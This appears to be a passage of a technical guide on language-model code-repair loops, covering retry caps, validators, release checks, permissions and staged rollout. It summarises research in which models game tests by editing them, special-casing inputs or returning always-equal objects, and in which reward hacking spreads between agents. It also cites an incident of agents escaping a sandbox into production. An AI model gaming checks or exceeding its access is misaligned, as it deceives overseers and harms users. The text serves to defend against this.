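In most practical loops, a validator such as a compiler or a set of tests checks each attempt. If the attempt passes, the loop ends. Otherwise the model receives the errors and tries again. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) studies how much each further repair adds. It tests four published tools, one of them in two versions, and a simple chat-style loop on writing code, writing tests and translating code between programming languages. Each tool used three inexpensive models and could make up to ten repairs.

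The table shows how much each repair raised the number of completed tasks over the previous step, averaged over the models. The last column estimates how much of the total gain from ten repairs came from the first three. This estimate is approximate because it is calculated by compounding the averages.

| Tool and task | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 | Repair 5 | Share of gain from first three |
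|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-style loop, tests | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% | 77% |
| INTERVENOR, code | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 67% |
| CASCADE, tests | 14.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 94% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, code | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 91% |
| The same, no tests in first prompt | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 97% |
| LDB, translation | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 96% |

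The 871 percent figure reflects a very low starting point, because the model had not seen the tests before its first attempt. Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the first three or four repairs bring most of the achievable gain. They also found that the curves depended more on the tool than on the model, so improving the feedback may help more than allowing more attempts. They did not repeat every run, and stronger models may need fewer repairs.

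*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) gives similar results for seven models on short Python problems, where the first two repair attempts produced 76 to 95 percent of the gain from all four. On one set of problems, the models eventually fixed about 77 percent of failures caused by an undefined name, but only about 45 percent of those where the program ran and gave a wrong answer. A retry should therefore be more likely to work when the checkout crashes with a clear error message than when it charges the wrong total.

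These gains are compatible with the damage that Wang-Lin and colleagues found, because the two kinds of loop treat correct code differently. A validated loop stops as soon as the code passes, so the model never gets the chance to spoil it. If the validator is perfect, d is effectively zero and the formula becomes

c(k) = 1 − (1 − r)^k·(1 − c(0))

The share of initial failures repaired can only rise as the loop makes more attempts. If each attempt fixed half of the remaining failures, three attempts would clear 87.5 percent of the initial failures. In practice, the easy failures are fixed first, so the repair rate falls and the total levels off early. Real validators also accept some wrong code, and the next section covers how such release checks affect both rates.

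Gao and colleagues observed both patterns in the same runs. They had Qwen2.5-7B revise 30 small Python programs three times each, with five repetitions. The model received current test results before each revision and had to continue even when the code was already correct.

| | After revision 1 | After revision 2 | After revision 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct now | 82.0% | 67.3% | 69.3% |
| Correct at least once so far | 82.0% | 84.7% | 85.3% |

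The code that the loop would deliver got worse with more revisions, although counting every task solved so far made the revisions look helpful. By the end, 16 percent of the runs had found a correct program and then replaced it with an incorrect one. A loop should therefore store the last version that passed its checks and return to it if later attempts fail.

### Choosing a cap

Three or four attempts is a reasonable starting point when a validator checks each one. The evidence gives little reason to allow a second attempt without a validator. The loop should count drafts separately from releases, because a failed draft in a test environment wastes time and money, while a failed release can harm customers. A loop might therefore allow four drafts but only one release before it escalates.

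A team with enough records can calculate its own cap. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, model the usefulness of attempt t as

E(t) = E(0)·e^(−λt)

where λ is how quickly a model's attempts lose their value. The time until a share s of the initial usefulness is gone is ln(1/(1 − s))/λ. For the model Devstral, λ was 0.64, so an 80 percent loss takes 1.61/0.64, or about 2.5 attempts, which rounds up to a cap of three. Most of the models in the study lost 60 to 80 percent of their debugging ability within two or three attempts. These were older models on easy problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 94 percent of the problems immediately, which left too few failures to fit a curve. A team using a current model would need records of faults that are hard enough to defeat it several times.

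Large changes can justify more passes. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes an agent, running on a GPT-5.6 model, that restructured 189 files of a commercial application. The agent first wrote a specification and then repeatedly compared the code with it. Abenhaïm stopped after two consecutive reviews found nothing, which took 17 reviews and 116 corrections. A cap of three reviews would have left 85 of those corrections unmade. Stopping at the first review with few findings would also have been premature, since the fifth review found two problems and the eighth found thirteen. This is one case, reported by the tool's developer, and no independent test showed that each correction was an improvement. Still, the agent eventually stopped finding faults, probably because it had a fixed document to compare the code with, which the models in the competition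 experiment lacked.

A cap works only if the loop cannot reset it. Suppose the checkout loop may make three attempts per alert, and the alert fires again every ten minutes while orders keep failing. The loop could then make 18 attempts an hour, or 432 a day, without exceeding its limit. The cap should instead limit attempts per service over a period of time, and only a person or a sustained recovery should reset the count.

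### Remembering versions and edits

To detect cycles, the loop can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, after every edit to the code. If a new hash matches an old one, the program has returned to an earlier version and the loop should stop. The loop should remove comments and standardise spacing before hashing, since a model may undo its change but word a comment differently. Hashing still misses versions that behave the same but have different text. Comparing which tests fail after each attempt catches some of these, because a recurring set of failures suggests that the loop is cycling.

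A new version can match an old one for good reason. It may be a deliberate rollback, or the old version may be right again because a supplier reversed its own change. The loop should therefore compare versions within one incident, exempt deliberate rollbacks, and stop and ask about any other match.

Listing earlier attempts in the prompt can also help the model avoid some cycles. If the model had seen that it removed the "+ 1" one pass earlier, it would have had a reason not to put it back, although Wang-Lin and colleagues did not test this. Gloaguen and colleagues found indirect evidence that seeing past changes helps. Sonnet 4.6 checked the project's change history in 64 percent of the runs where it correctly left fixed code alone, and in 31 percent of the runs where it edited the code needlessly. But careful runs may include more checks of every kind, so checking the history may not have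 caused the difference.

Outdated test reports can also mislead the model. In one task used by Gao and colleagues, a program had to shift letters by 4 places in the alphabet, but an early version shifted them by 12. After the repair, the researchers showed Qwen2.5-7B the faulty version's test report as if it described the current version. The model changed the 4 back to 12 in all five runs. Across all tasks, outdated reports led a larger Qwen model to break 34 of 135 correct programs, compared with 4 of 135 with current reports. Each test result in the prompt should therefore include the hash of the code version that produced it, and the loop should rerun the tests if that hash doesn't match the current code.

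### Starting afresh

When a repair fails, the loop can discard it and give the model the original problem again instead of revising further. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches at equal numbers of programs and found that varied first attempts helped more than repeatedly repairing a weak one. With GPT-4 on programming-competition problems, ten fresh programs with one repair each succeeded 5 percent more often than twenty fresh programs without repairs. Two fresh programs with ten repairs each succeeded 3 percent less often than 22 fresh programs.

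Newer models make better use of error messages. Arimbur compared up to five attempts with feedback against five independent attempts. Repair with feedback scored higher with two of the four models, Llama 3.3 70B (93.3 against 90.9 percent) and Llama 4 Scout (89.6 against 86.0 percent). It tied with a third model, scored lower only with the smallest, and used fewer tokens with all four. The two approaches ran at different temperatures, so the feedback may not explain the whole difference.

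These results support one or two revisions followed by a fresh start. Adnan and Kuhn also recommend starting fresh once a model's attempts have lost most of their value, and they clear the whole conversation so that the model stops pursuing a failed idea. This seems to conflict with keeping earlier edits in the prompt. A reasonable compromise is to drop the old reasoning and keep a short list of rejected changes with the test each one failed, though neither study tried this.

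### Limits on time and money

A cap on attempts doesn't limit the cost of each one, because an agent may run a few commands or several hundred before it submits anything. In Wynter's tests without the checker, Haiku 4.5 averaged 43 steps per faulty change and Sonnet 5.5 averaged 12. Although Haiku is the smaller model, it cost $0.18 per change, compared with $0.06 for Sonnet. Fable 5.1 cost $0.91 per change and produced no more working repairs than Sonnet.

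During an outage, time is usually a tighter limit on attempts than the price of the model. Four ten-minute attempts mean forty minutes of failed orders, when a person might have rolled back the update in five. Price is rarely a good reason to stop. If a repair would avert a loss of $10,000, even a 1 percent chance of success is worth $100, far more than any of these attempts cost.

Most of the code in routine reviews is sound, so the cost of unnecessary edits adds up. Fable's reviews of correct changes cost $0.73 each on average, and it altered every one of those changes. A team that sent it a thousand correct changes a month would pay $730 for edits it didn't need, plus the cost of having someone examine them.

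The loop needs limits on both money and time, set per incident and per day. Ordinary code outside the model's permissions should track usage and end the session when any limit is reached. It should also discard any unfinished edit so that no half-written patch stays in place.

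## Checking a repair before it takes effect

The validated loops in the previous section stop once the code passes a check, which helps only if code that passes is usually right. Suppose the model repairs the failing checkout by removing the voucher lookup. Orders no longer raise errors, so the alarm clears, and every test that doesn't involve a voucher passes. But customers with valid vouchers, who had no trouble before, now pay full price. The program still can't handle an expired voucher, so the errors will return when somebody restores the lookup.

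Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests, and correct if the program then does what its owner wants. This distinction became a central concern in 2015, when two groups re-examined the automatic repair tools of the time. In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) audited 33 studies relevant to how well checks can distinguish correct patches from those that are only plausible.

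### How early repair tools passed their tests

The best known of these tools, GenProg, deleted lines from a faulty program or copied in lines from elsewhere in it, and kept the changes that passed the tests. Its developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in C programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found correct patches for only two. For 37 of the 55 defects, no patch produced the right output on the tests. These patches had passed because some test scripts checked only whether the program ended normally. Of the 110 GenProg patches that produced the right output, 104 amounted to deleting functionality.

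To show how little the search contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. Kali found correct patches for three defects and plausible ones for 27, compared with two and 18 for GenProg. They then corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and ran GenProg again on the defects it had patched wrongly. GenProg produced no patches, so the better tests had blocked the bad patches without helping it find correct ones.

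In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, published the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues used one set of tests to guide the repair of 998 short student programs and an independent set to judge the results. When a program already passed most of its tests, the repair tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them. Repair loops usually work on programs like this, because a service in use passes nearly all its tests. Beginners who fixed their own programs also wrote patches that passed the tests they were working towards but failed others.

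### When a language model fits the test

Language models can write the new logic that GenProg could not, but their patches can still overfit the tests they are checked against. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 449 real issues from Python projects. Because a new issue rarely comes with a test, the researchers had the same model write both a patch and a test from the issue's description. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test, but 50 of those (21.8 percent) failed the developers' own tests, which the model had not seen.

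For the other 220 issues, a loop gave the model the test and its results and let it revise its patch up to 15 times. Another 22 patches then passed the generated test, but 14 of them (64 percent) failed the hidden tests, compared with 22 percent of the patches that had passed at once. Part of this gap is probably because the remaining issues were harder. Still, a loop should record how many attempts each patch needed and require more evidence for those that needed several.

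One of the revised patches, for example, was meant to make the web framework Django display stored data as JSON. It passed the generated test, which used only one simple value, but it also caught every conversion error and showed an empty placeholder instead. Data that JSON cannot represent therefore vanished from the page, whereas the developers' test required it to appear in its original form.

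Ahmed and colleagues also withheld the generated test and told the model only whether its patch had passed. Fewer patches passed, and 13 of the 18 that passed failed the hidden tests. Even when the model could see the developers' tests for the issue, 13 of the 223 patches that passed them broke something else. The models are old, so current rates will differ, but using a stronger model adds no information about cases that neither the issue nor the test mentions.

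### Editing and special-casing tests

A model can also pass a test it has reason to think is wrong. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed tests to contradict the written specification, then told models to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. No solution that followed the specification could pass, so they counted every pass as cheating. In the version that altered one expected value, GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of tasks from large projects but only 2.9 percent of short competition problems.

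The models used four methods:

- They edited the tests.
- They recognised the test's input and returned the answer it expected.
- They returned an object that reported itself equal to anything.
- They counted how often the test called a function and changed the answer accordingly.

Making the tests read-only stops models from editing them, which was how Claude models did most of their cheating, but it doesn't block the other three methods. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks.

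Letting the model stop and ask for a person also reduced cheating. On tasks with contradictory tests, it lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 percent and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49 to 12 percent, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. A strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate from 92 to 1 percent on short problems, but only from 66 to 54 percent on large projects, which are closer to the code a repair loop works on.

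### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) tested newer models in groups. Its 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test and was told not to bypass or special-case tests. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or stop and report the fault.

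Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Thirty of 68 single agents cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given it. A repair loop's prompt should therefore describe the behaviour the owner wants and include as little as possible about what will get a patch accepted.

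When the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection, since most agents still copied a cheat that the automatic check had labelled rejected. When a second model reviewed the submissions, it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats in the record still cheated. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent.

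Vaid also connected 256 agents in networks where each saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. By the fourth round, 12 percent of agents cheated where honest agents had posted warnings, compared with 30 percent where honest agents had stayed silent. Warnings were far less effective after the system had accepted a cheat, with 82 percent of agents still cheating.

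These rates come from an unfavourable setting, since correct code could never pass and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every case and reported the faulty test all 84 times that it could see an accepted cheat. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When fresh agents took over with only written notes, 39 percent cheated.

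In a repair loop, the shared record might be an incident log, a list of earlier patches or the repository itself. The previous section suggested keeping a short list of rejected changes in the prompt so that the model doesn't repeat them. Vaid's results are a reason to leave the code of any patch that gamed a test out of that list and state only why the loop rejected it. Vaid did not test removing rejected cheats from the record, so it is unknown whether this stops the copying. Vaid recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

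### What a check does to the long-run share of correct code

The effect of a release check on the two-state formula is easy to work out. As before, r is the repair rate and d is the damage rate. Let a be the probability that the check accepts a change that repairs the code, and b the probability that it accepts one that breaks it. If the check rejects a change, the old code stays in place. One pass then repairs incorrect code with probability a·r and breaks correct code with probability b·d, so the long-run share of correct code becomes

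c* = a·r/(a·r + b·d)

The table applies this to the rates that Wang-Lin and colleagues measured for Gemini's single edits, where r is 0.062 and d is 0.293.

| Release check | a | b | Correct in the long run | Correct after ten passes, if all code starts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 17% | 18% |
| Accepts a fifth of harmful changes | 0.95 | 0.20 | 50% | 64% |
| Accepts a twentieth of harmful changes | 0.95 | 0.05 | 80% | 89% |

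The same model, with the same habit of breaking working code, ends up with 17, 50 or 80 percent correct code depending on the check. Rearranging the formula shows why:

c*/(1 − c*) = (a/b)·(r/d)

The check multiplies the odds of correct code by a/b, where a is the share of good repairs it accepts and b is the share of harmful changes it accepts. Since a is already 0.95 and cannot exceed 1, nearly all further improvement must come from a smaller b. To keep 99 percent of the code correct with this model, the check could accept only about one in 500 harmful changes. A stricter check may also reject more good repairs. With a at 0.5 and b at 0.01, 91 percent of the code is correct in the long run, but the check rejects half the good repairs, so faults last longer.

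Real filters can fall well short of the figures in the table. Wu and colleagues describe an older one, PATCH-SIM, based on the assumption that a good patch changes the program's behaviour less on passing tests than on failing ones. It kept all 29 correct patches in a sample and rejected 62 of 110 incorrect ones, so a was 1 and b was 0.44. With Gemini's rates, those values would give only 33 percent correct code. The value of a was also too favourable, because the same filter rejected 16 of 194 patches by human developers. The comparison is rough, since the incorrect patches in that sample had already passed some tests.

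The formula assumes that each harmful change has one chance to pass the check, but a loop that allows four drafts gives it more. If all four are harmful and the check accepts each with probability 0.05, the chance that one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19 percent. This assumes that the model learns nothing from the rejections, but the revised patches in Ahmed and colleagues' study suggest that it may learn to satisfy the check without fixing the fault. A team should therefore measure b over a whole repair session, including every retry.

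### Repairs to a running program

Unlike a source patch, a repair to the live state of a crashed program can't wait long for checks. The model's code also runs inside the process that serves customers. *Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents HealBench, a benchmark for such repairs, and HealGuard, a safety check.

HealBench contains 265 errors from 18 repositories, selected from 22,341 errors collected from the tests of open-source Python projects. In each case, a known bug in the project's own code caused the crash, and the process was still alive afterwards. The numerical library numpy and the data analysis library pandas supplied 62 percent of the cases. The framework repairs a crashed program the same way as Healer, described earlier, but first lets an agent inspect variables and read source files.

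Tan and colleagues tested Healer and three general coding agents, each with three models. The best combination, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6-Terra, resumed execution in 38.11 percent of cases and passed the target test in 28.68 percent. Healer with the same model reached 29.43 and 16.98 percent. Healer had done more than twice as well with the much older GPT-4 on small competition programs, so large repositories are considerably harder. Tan and colleagues ran each combination only once per case.

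Some runs passed their tests despite harmful side effects. The web browser qutebrowser crashed while reading a damaged cache of ad-blocking rules, and Healer's code deleted the cache file before reporting the error. The run still passed because the test checked only the error message. In another run, the code correctly copied a user's cookies but also printed their names and values, which could expose session data.

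HealGuard looks for such effects with taint tracking, a security technique that labels untrusted data and follows it through a program. The image library Pillow provides an example. When an image file ends too early and causes a crash, an agent can get past the error by switching on a global option that permits truncated images. The same option makes Pillow skip some integrity checks on later images. HealGuard's design deals with this as follows:

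1. Developers list the operations they want to protect and, for each, the input that decides what it does. For deleting a file, this is the path. For Pillow's integrity check, it is the option that determines whether the check runs.
2. Before the agent's code runs, HealGuard rejects it if it uses Python features that obscure its effects, such as running text as code.
3. After the code has run, HealGuard labels everything that the code wrote or changed. Here, the truncated-image option gets a label.
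4. The label spreads with the data. If the program copies the option or computes another value from it, the result carries the label too.
5. Before the program resumes, static analysis, which examines code without running it, searches for a path from a labelled value to a protected input. The option leads directly to the integrity check, so HealGuard should reject the repair and raise the original error.
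6. If the analysis can't settle the question, the program resumes with a guard in front of each protected operation. The guard blocks the operation unless it can establish that the input does not depend on the repair.

Rejecting a repair does not undo it. If the surrounding program catches the original error and continues, the truncated-image option stays on until something resets it.

Across all combinations, 545 runs passed the target test, and HealGuard flagged 95 of them (17.4 percent). A flag means a changed value may reach a protected operation, not that harm occurred. To measure accuracy, Tan and colleagues constructed 342 unsafe cases and 342 safe ones. HealGuard blocked every unsafe case, but it also blocked 234 safe ones, a false positive rate of 68.42 percent. Static analysis caught 177 of the unsafe cases and caused only 12 of the false alarms. The guards caught the other 165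 unsafe cases but blocked 222 safe ones, because they treat any input as suspect unless they can prove it is safe.

Neither figure predicts how well HealGuard would work in service, because the researchers generated the cases from templates around 62 crash points, gave them provisional labels, and applied HealGuard to saved records instead of live programs. Reviewers also labelled a more natural sample of 265 runs by one agent. HealGuard caught all 17 unsafe runs and blocked 49 of the 248 safe ones, or 20 percent. With only 17 unsafe runs, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 16 percent.

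This caution also blocks some good repairs. With HealGuard's decisions applied, the best combination's passing runs fall from 76 to 62. Tan and colleagues consider this acceptable because a wrongly blocked repair only brings back the crash that would have happened anyway. That is reasonable when the crash affects one order, but less so in another case they describe, where one malformed image crashed a language-model server and dropped every other user's request.

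HealGuard also cannot check whether a value is correct. Suppose the shop lists the amount charged as a protected input. HealGuard would then block the correct repair, which sets the discount to zero, as well as a repair that gives the goods away by setting the order total to zero, because both values reach that input. To allow the correct repair, the shop needs a further check, such as whether the total equals the listed prices minus any valid discount.

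### What each kind of check misses

The same holds for source patches, where every available check has characteristic gaps. The table lists them for the checkout.

| Check | A bad repair it can catch | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tests | A patch that breaks ordinary orders | Any behaviour that nobody wrote a test for |
| Hidden tests | A patch that recognises the visible tests | Cases that the hidden tests also omit |
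| Static analysis | A calculation that may use an empty value | A wrong price from technically sound code |
| Replayed traffic | A patch that removes valid discounts | Situations absent from the recording |
| A second model | Obvious special-casing of a test | Subtle changes across many files, and misunderstandings it shares with the repairer |
| Human review | A patch that breaks an unwritten business rule | Faults that show only when the code runs |

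Tests can miss faulty patches. PatchDiff, a study by Wu and colleagues, examined 877 patches that had passed a benchmark's selected tests. Running all the developers' tests exposed 68 as wrong. The study also compared each patch's behaviour with that of the developers' fix on newly generated inputs. This flagged 260 patches, 215 of which had passed all the developers' tests. A difference in behaviour is not always a fault, though. People inspected 77 of the flagged patches and judged 22 incorrect and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

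Replaying recorded traffic is a similar comparison, which runs the same past orders through the old and new versions of the checkout. The shop has no reference fix, but it knows which results should change. Orders with expired vouchers should now succeed, and every other order should cost the same as before. The repair that removed the voucher lookup would fail this check. The replay has to use stand-ins for outside services so that it doesn't charge anyone's card. If the stand-in for a voucher supplier returns replies recorded before the supplier changed its format, expired vouchers still return zero and the fault never appears.

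Hidden tests can also reject a valid repair because it differs from the one their author had in mind. In another project that Wu and colleagues cover, researchers strengthened a benchmark's tests and then found that, for 53 of its 500 tasks, the added tests depended on incidental details of the developers' fix. Generated tests can reject an even larger share of valid repairs. When one group used them to filter patches, 47.8 percent of the patches that passed were good, but the filter had rejected four-fifths of the good ones.

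Static analysers apply general rules, so they cannot check requirements specific to one program, such as what an expired voucher should be worth. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* that a clean report does not establish security either. They recommend running checks that match the particular threat, such as trying to exploit the weakness.

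A second model can catch most cheating on small tasks. Vaid's reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and the monitors that Zhong and colleagues built detected 86 to 89 percent of cheating on short problems but only 42 to 65 percent on large projects. A patch to a live service is more like the large projects, so a team should not expect the higher detection rates.

People disagree about patches too. In a study that Wu and colleagues include, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches. Five developers assessed each patch, and all five agreed on only 118. The developers had not worked on the projects, so a project's own engineers might do better. Review also has to be able to stop a release. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review, where a change can go ahead despite a recorded rejection, from an effective gate, where a rejection prevents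 the release.

### Checks that fail together

Combining checks helps only to the extent that they miss different harmful repairs. Suppose two checks each accept 95 percent of good repairs and 20 percent of harmful ones, and the system releases only repairs that both accept. If their mistakes are independent, 4 percent of harmful repairs get through, and the long-run share of correct code with Gemini's rates rises from 50 percent with one check to 83 percent with both. If the second check accepts half of the harmful repairs that the first accepts, the share is 66 percent. If it accepts all of them, the share is 49 percent, slightly worse than with one check, because the second check still rejects some good repairs.

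Wu and colleagues distinguish several ways a check can lose its independence. The same model may have written both the patch and the test, and misread the issue in both. The repairer may have seen the test's results while revising. The test may have been in the model's training data. Hiding the test until the patch is final prevents only the second problem, so a record that only calls a test "independent" omits most of what an engineer needs to know.

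Even a mathematical proof can approve a faulty repair. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to speed up a database. It made the database six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but the new version stored nothing. The benchmark used predictable values, so the program generated them again on request. The written requirements did not state that the database must keep the data customers give it, which the paper calls a requirement gap. The test data also did not resemble real data, which the paper calls a model gap, where "model" means the assumptions about the environment. A proof based on the same requirements and assumptions would have approved the program, and any number of additional reviewing agents might have done so too.

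A check's independence therefore depends more on the information it uses than on who or what performs it. Suppose an outside supplier starts returning an empty value for some vouchers. The repairer, the test generator and the reviewing model may all read the shop's code and conclude that an empty value means no discount. If it means that the supplier's service is temporarily unavailable, the patch will deny customers discounts they are owed, and all three will approve it. The supplier's documentation would reveal the mistake. Customer complaints might too, but only after release. The staged releases in the next section are partly for faults that no advance check can detect.

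### What the repairer must be unable to change

A check is also worthless if the repairer can alter it. The model needs write access to the code it repairs, but not to any of the following:

- the existing tests, their expected results, and the recorded traffic
- the program that runs the tests, its settings, and the software it depends on
- the code that counts failed orders, the alert thresholds, and outside figures such as the bank's payment totals
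- the list of protected operations, and the labels and guards of a tool like HealGuard
- the record of verdicts, versions and attempts

The software that runs the tests and the code that reads their results both need protection and scrutiny. Wu and colleagues note that in one early experiment on repairing the interpreter for the programming language PHP, the patched interpreter helped run its own tests. When researchers corrected how one benchmark parsed its test logs, the verdicts on 79 patches changed, even though the patches and tests stayed the same. A release check should therefore keep the result of each individual test and treat a skipped or missing test as a failure.

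Permissions have to enforce these limits because models can ignore instructions. Zhong and colleagues explicitly told models not to modify tests, and many did anyway. Krentsel and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which agents trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test escaped its isolated environment and broke into production systems. Hidden tests should therefore be on a machine that the repairer can't reach.

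The repairer submits only its proposed change. A separate service applies the change to a clean copy of the code, replaces all the test files with protected originals and runs the checks. It then stores the result with a hash of the version it tested. Jarmak recommends making that result unalterable and checking any further edit as a new candidate. Otherwise the model could pass the tests with one version and release another.

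The repairer may add its own tests in addition to the protected ones. A useful new test fails on the old code and passes on the patched code. This result shows that the patch changed something relevant, but the test may contain the same misunderstanding as the patch.

Sometimes a protected test is wrong, for example because it expects a reply that the supplier no longer sends. If the model then has no honest way to proceed, the loop recreates the conditions of *ImpossibleBench*. The model should be able to report the test and stop, so that a person can correct the test as a separate change.

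## Releasing repairs: scope, pace and undo

A repair can pass every check and still be wrong. The voucher patch from the previous section, for example, charges customers with valid vouchers full price whenever the supplier's service is down. The damage depends on how many orders the new code handles before somebody notices, and on how much of the harm the shop can reverse.

### Limiting what one repair can reach

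The blast radius of an action is the part of a system that a wrong action can harm. Permissions set its upper limit. If a model's credentials cover only the checkout's code and deployment, the model cannot delete the customer database, whatever its diagnosis of the fault.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes limits on agents that repair network equipment at a major cloud provider. Each agent may work only on assigned devices, such as those in one data centre. The system classes every action as read-only, low-risk, high-risk or destructive, and caps how often agents act and how many devices they affect at once. Before each action, it checks that the remaining equipment can carry the load and that no other work in progress would make the effect worse. For example, a shop can safely restart one of its two checkout servers, but customers can't check out if both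 restart at once.

Staged release further limits the damage from a bad repair by sending only a small share of traffic to the new version at first. Suppose the shop takes 3,000 orders an hour during the day and sends 1 percent of them to the patched checkout. The faulty voucher patch then handles 30 orders in the first hour instead of 3,000. If nothing looks wrong, the shop raises the share in steps. The old version keeps running alongside, so the shop can compare the two over the same period. A surge of visitors or a slow response from the bank affects both versions, so it doesn't distort the comparison.

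A small share also limits what the shop can learn. If 5 percent of orders carry a valid voucher, there is a 21 percent chance that none of the 30 orders will have one. Even when some do, the shop will not see the fault in the error rate, because an order at full price completes normally. The shop has to compare the prices customers pay under each version. It can also send a larger share of voucher orders to the new version, since the patch was meant to change those orders.

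Staging fails if the two versions cannot share data. For example, if the new version saves orders in a format the old one cannot read, those orders become unusable when the trial ends and the old version takes over. The loop should therefore not be allowed to change a data format and the code that uses it in the same release.

### Ranking actions by how easily they can be undone

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, present GuardedAct, a gate between a language model and the system it repairs. The model may propose only five kinds of action. GuardedAct tries each proposal in a simulated copy of the system and estimates its blast radius as

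B = Σ w(s)·p(s)

The sum covers every service within three steps of the target on a map of which services depend on which. Here w(s) is the traffic that service s carries, on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s) is the fraction of the simulated minute that it spends degraded. If a restart would degrade a payment service of weight 0.5 for a fifth of the minute and an email service of weight 0.2 for half of it, then B = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2.

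GuardedAct combines this with a reversibility score r for each type of action, which the researchers set from 30 labelled recoveries:

RC = 1 − (B/B_max)·(1 − r)

RC is rollback confidence, and B_max is the largest blast radius among the actions proposed for the incident. By default, an action runs automatically if RC is at least 0.6, and otherwise a person reviews it. The formula gives the last column of the table.

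| Action | Reversibility r | Largest blast radius that runs automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier configuration | 0.90 | Any |
| Limit the rate of requests | 0.45 | 73% of B_max |
| Shift traffic elsewhere | 0.30 | 57% of B_max |
| Drain work from a server | 0.20 | 50% of B_max |
| Restart | 0.10 | 44% of B_max |

Restarts rank last, probably because a restarted process loses whatever it held in memory and no later action can restore it. The ranking is more useful than the formula, which has two weaknesses. First, dividing by B_max compares an action only with the other proposals, so one disastrous proposal makes a bad one look acceptable. An absolute limit would prevent that. Second, a service counts as degraded only if its error rate rises by more than five percentage points or its slowest responses take over 50 percent longer. The voucher fault raised the checkout's error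 rate by 3.8 points, so GuardedAct would probably not have counted it as harm.

Cai and colleagues tested the gate on a demonstration social network running on a real cluster. They injected each of five kinds of fault, such as a memory leak or a wrong setting, 100 times. The faults and repairs were real, but the blast radius came from a simulation that replayed five minutes of recent measurements.

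| Method | Recovered within five minutes | Healthy services harmed | Actions sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 66.0% | 19.8% | 0% |
| Model limited to five actions | 78.0% | 14.2% | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 35% |

More than half of the reduction in harm came from restricting the model to five actions, before any simulation. A loop that writes source patches cannot use that restriction. The simulation took only about eight seconds per action, but human review is a larger burden. With the threshold at 0.9, harm fell below 2 percent, but people had to review 80 percent of the actions and recovery fell to 65 percent. The gate also depends on a correct diagnosis, because an action that looks harmless in the simulation will run even if it targets the wrong service.

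### How fast a loop may release

Suppose a patch takes 5 minutes to deploy and the shop averages its error rate over the last 15 minutes. The patch's full effect then shows 20 minutes after release. Take a patch that repairs the voucher fault completely, so that the true error rate falls from 4 percent to 0.2 percent as soon as the patch is live. With a steady flow of orders, a loop that wakes every 5 minutes reads the following:

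| Minutes after release | Error rate the loop reads | Minutes of the average that come from the new code |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0% | 0 |
| 10 | 2.7% | 5 |
| 15 | 1.5% | 10 |
| 20 | 0.2% | 15 |

The target is 0.5 percent, so the loop registers a failure at minutes 5, 10 and 15 and releases three more patches for a fault it has already repaired. The late-measuring loop described earlier also overcorrected, but it adjusted only one quantity, and those adjustments could be reversed. If each needless patch has a 5 percent chance of breaking something, there is a 14 percent chance that at least one of the three does. The extra patches also make it impossible to tell from the reading at minute 20 which patch worked.

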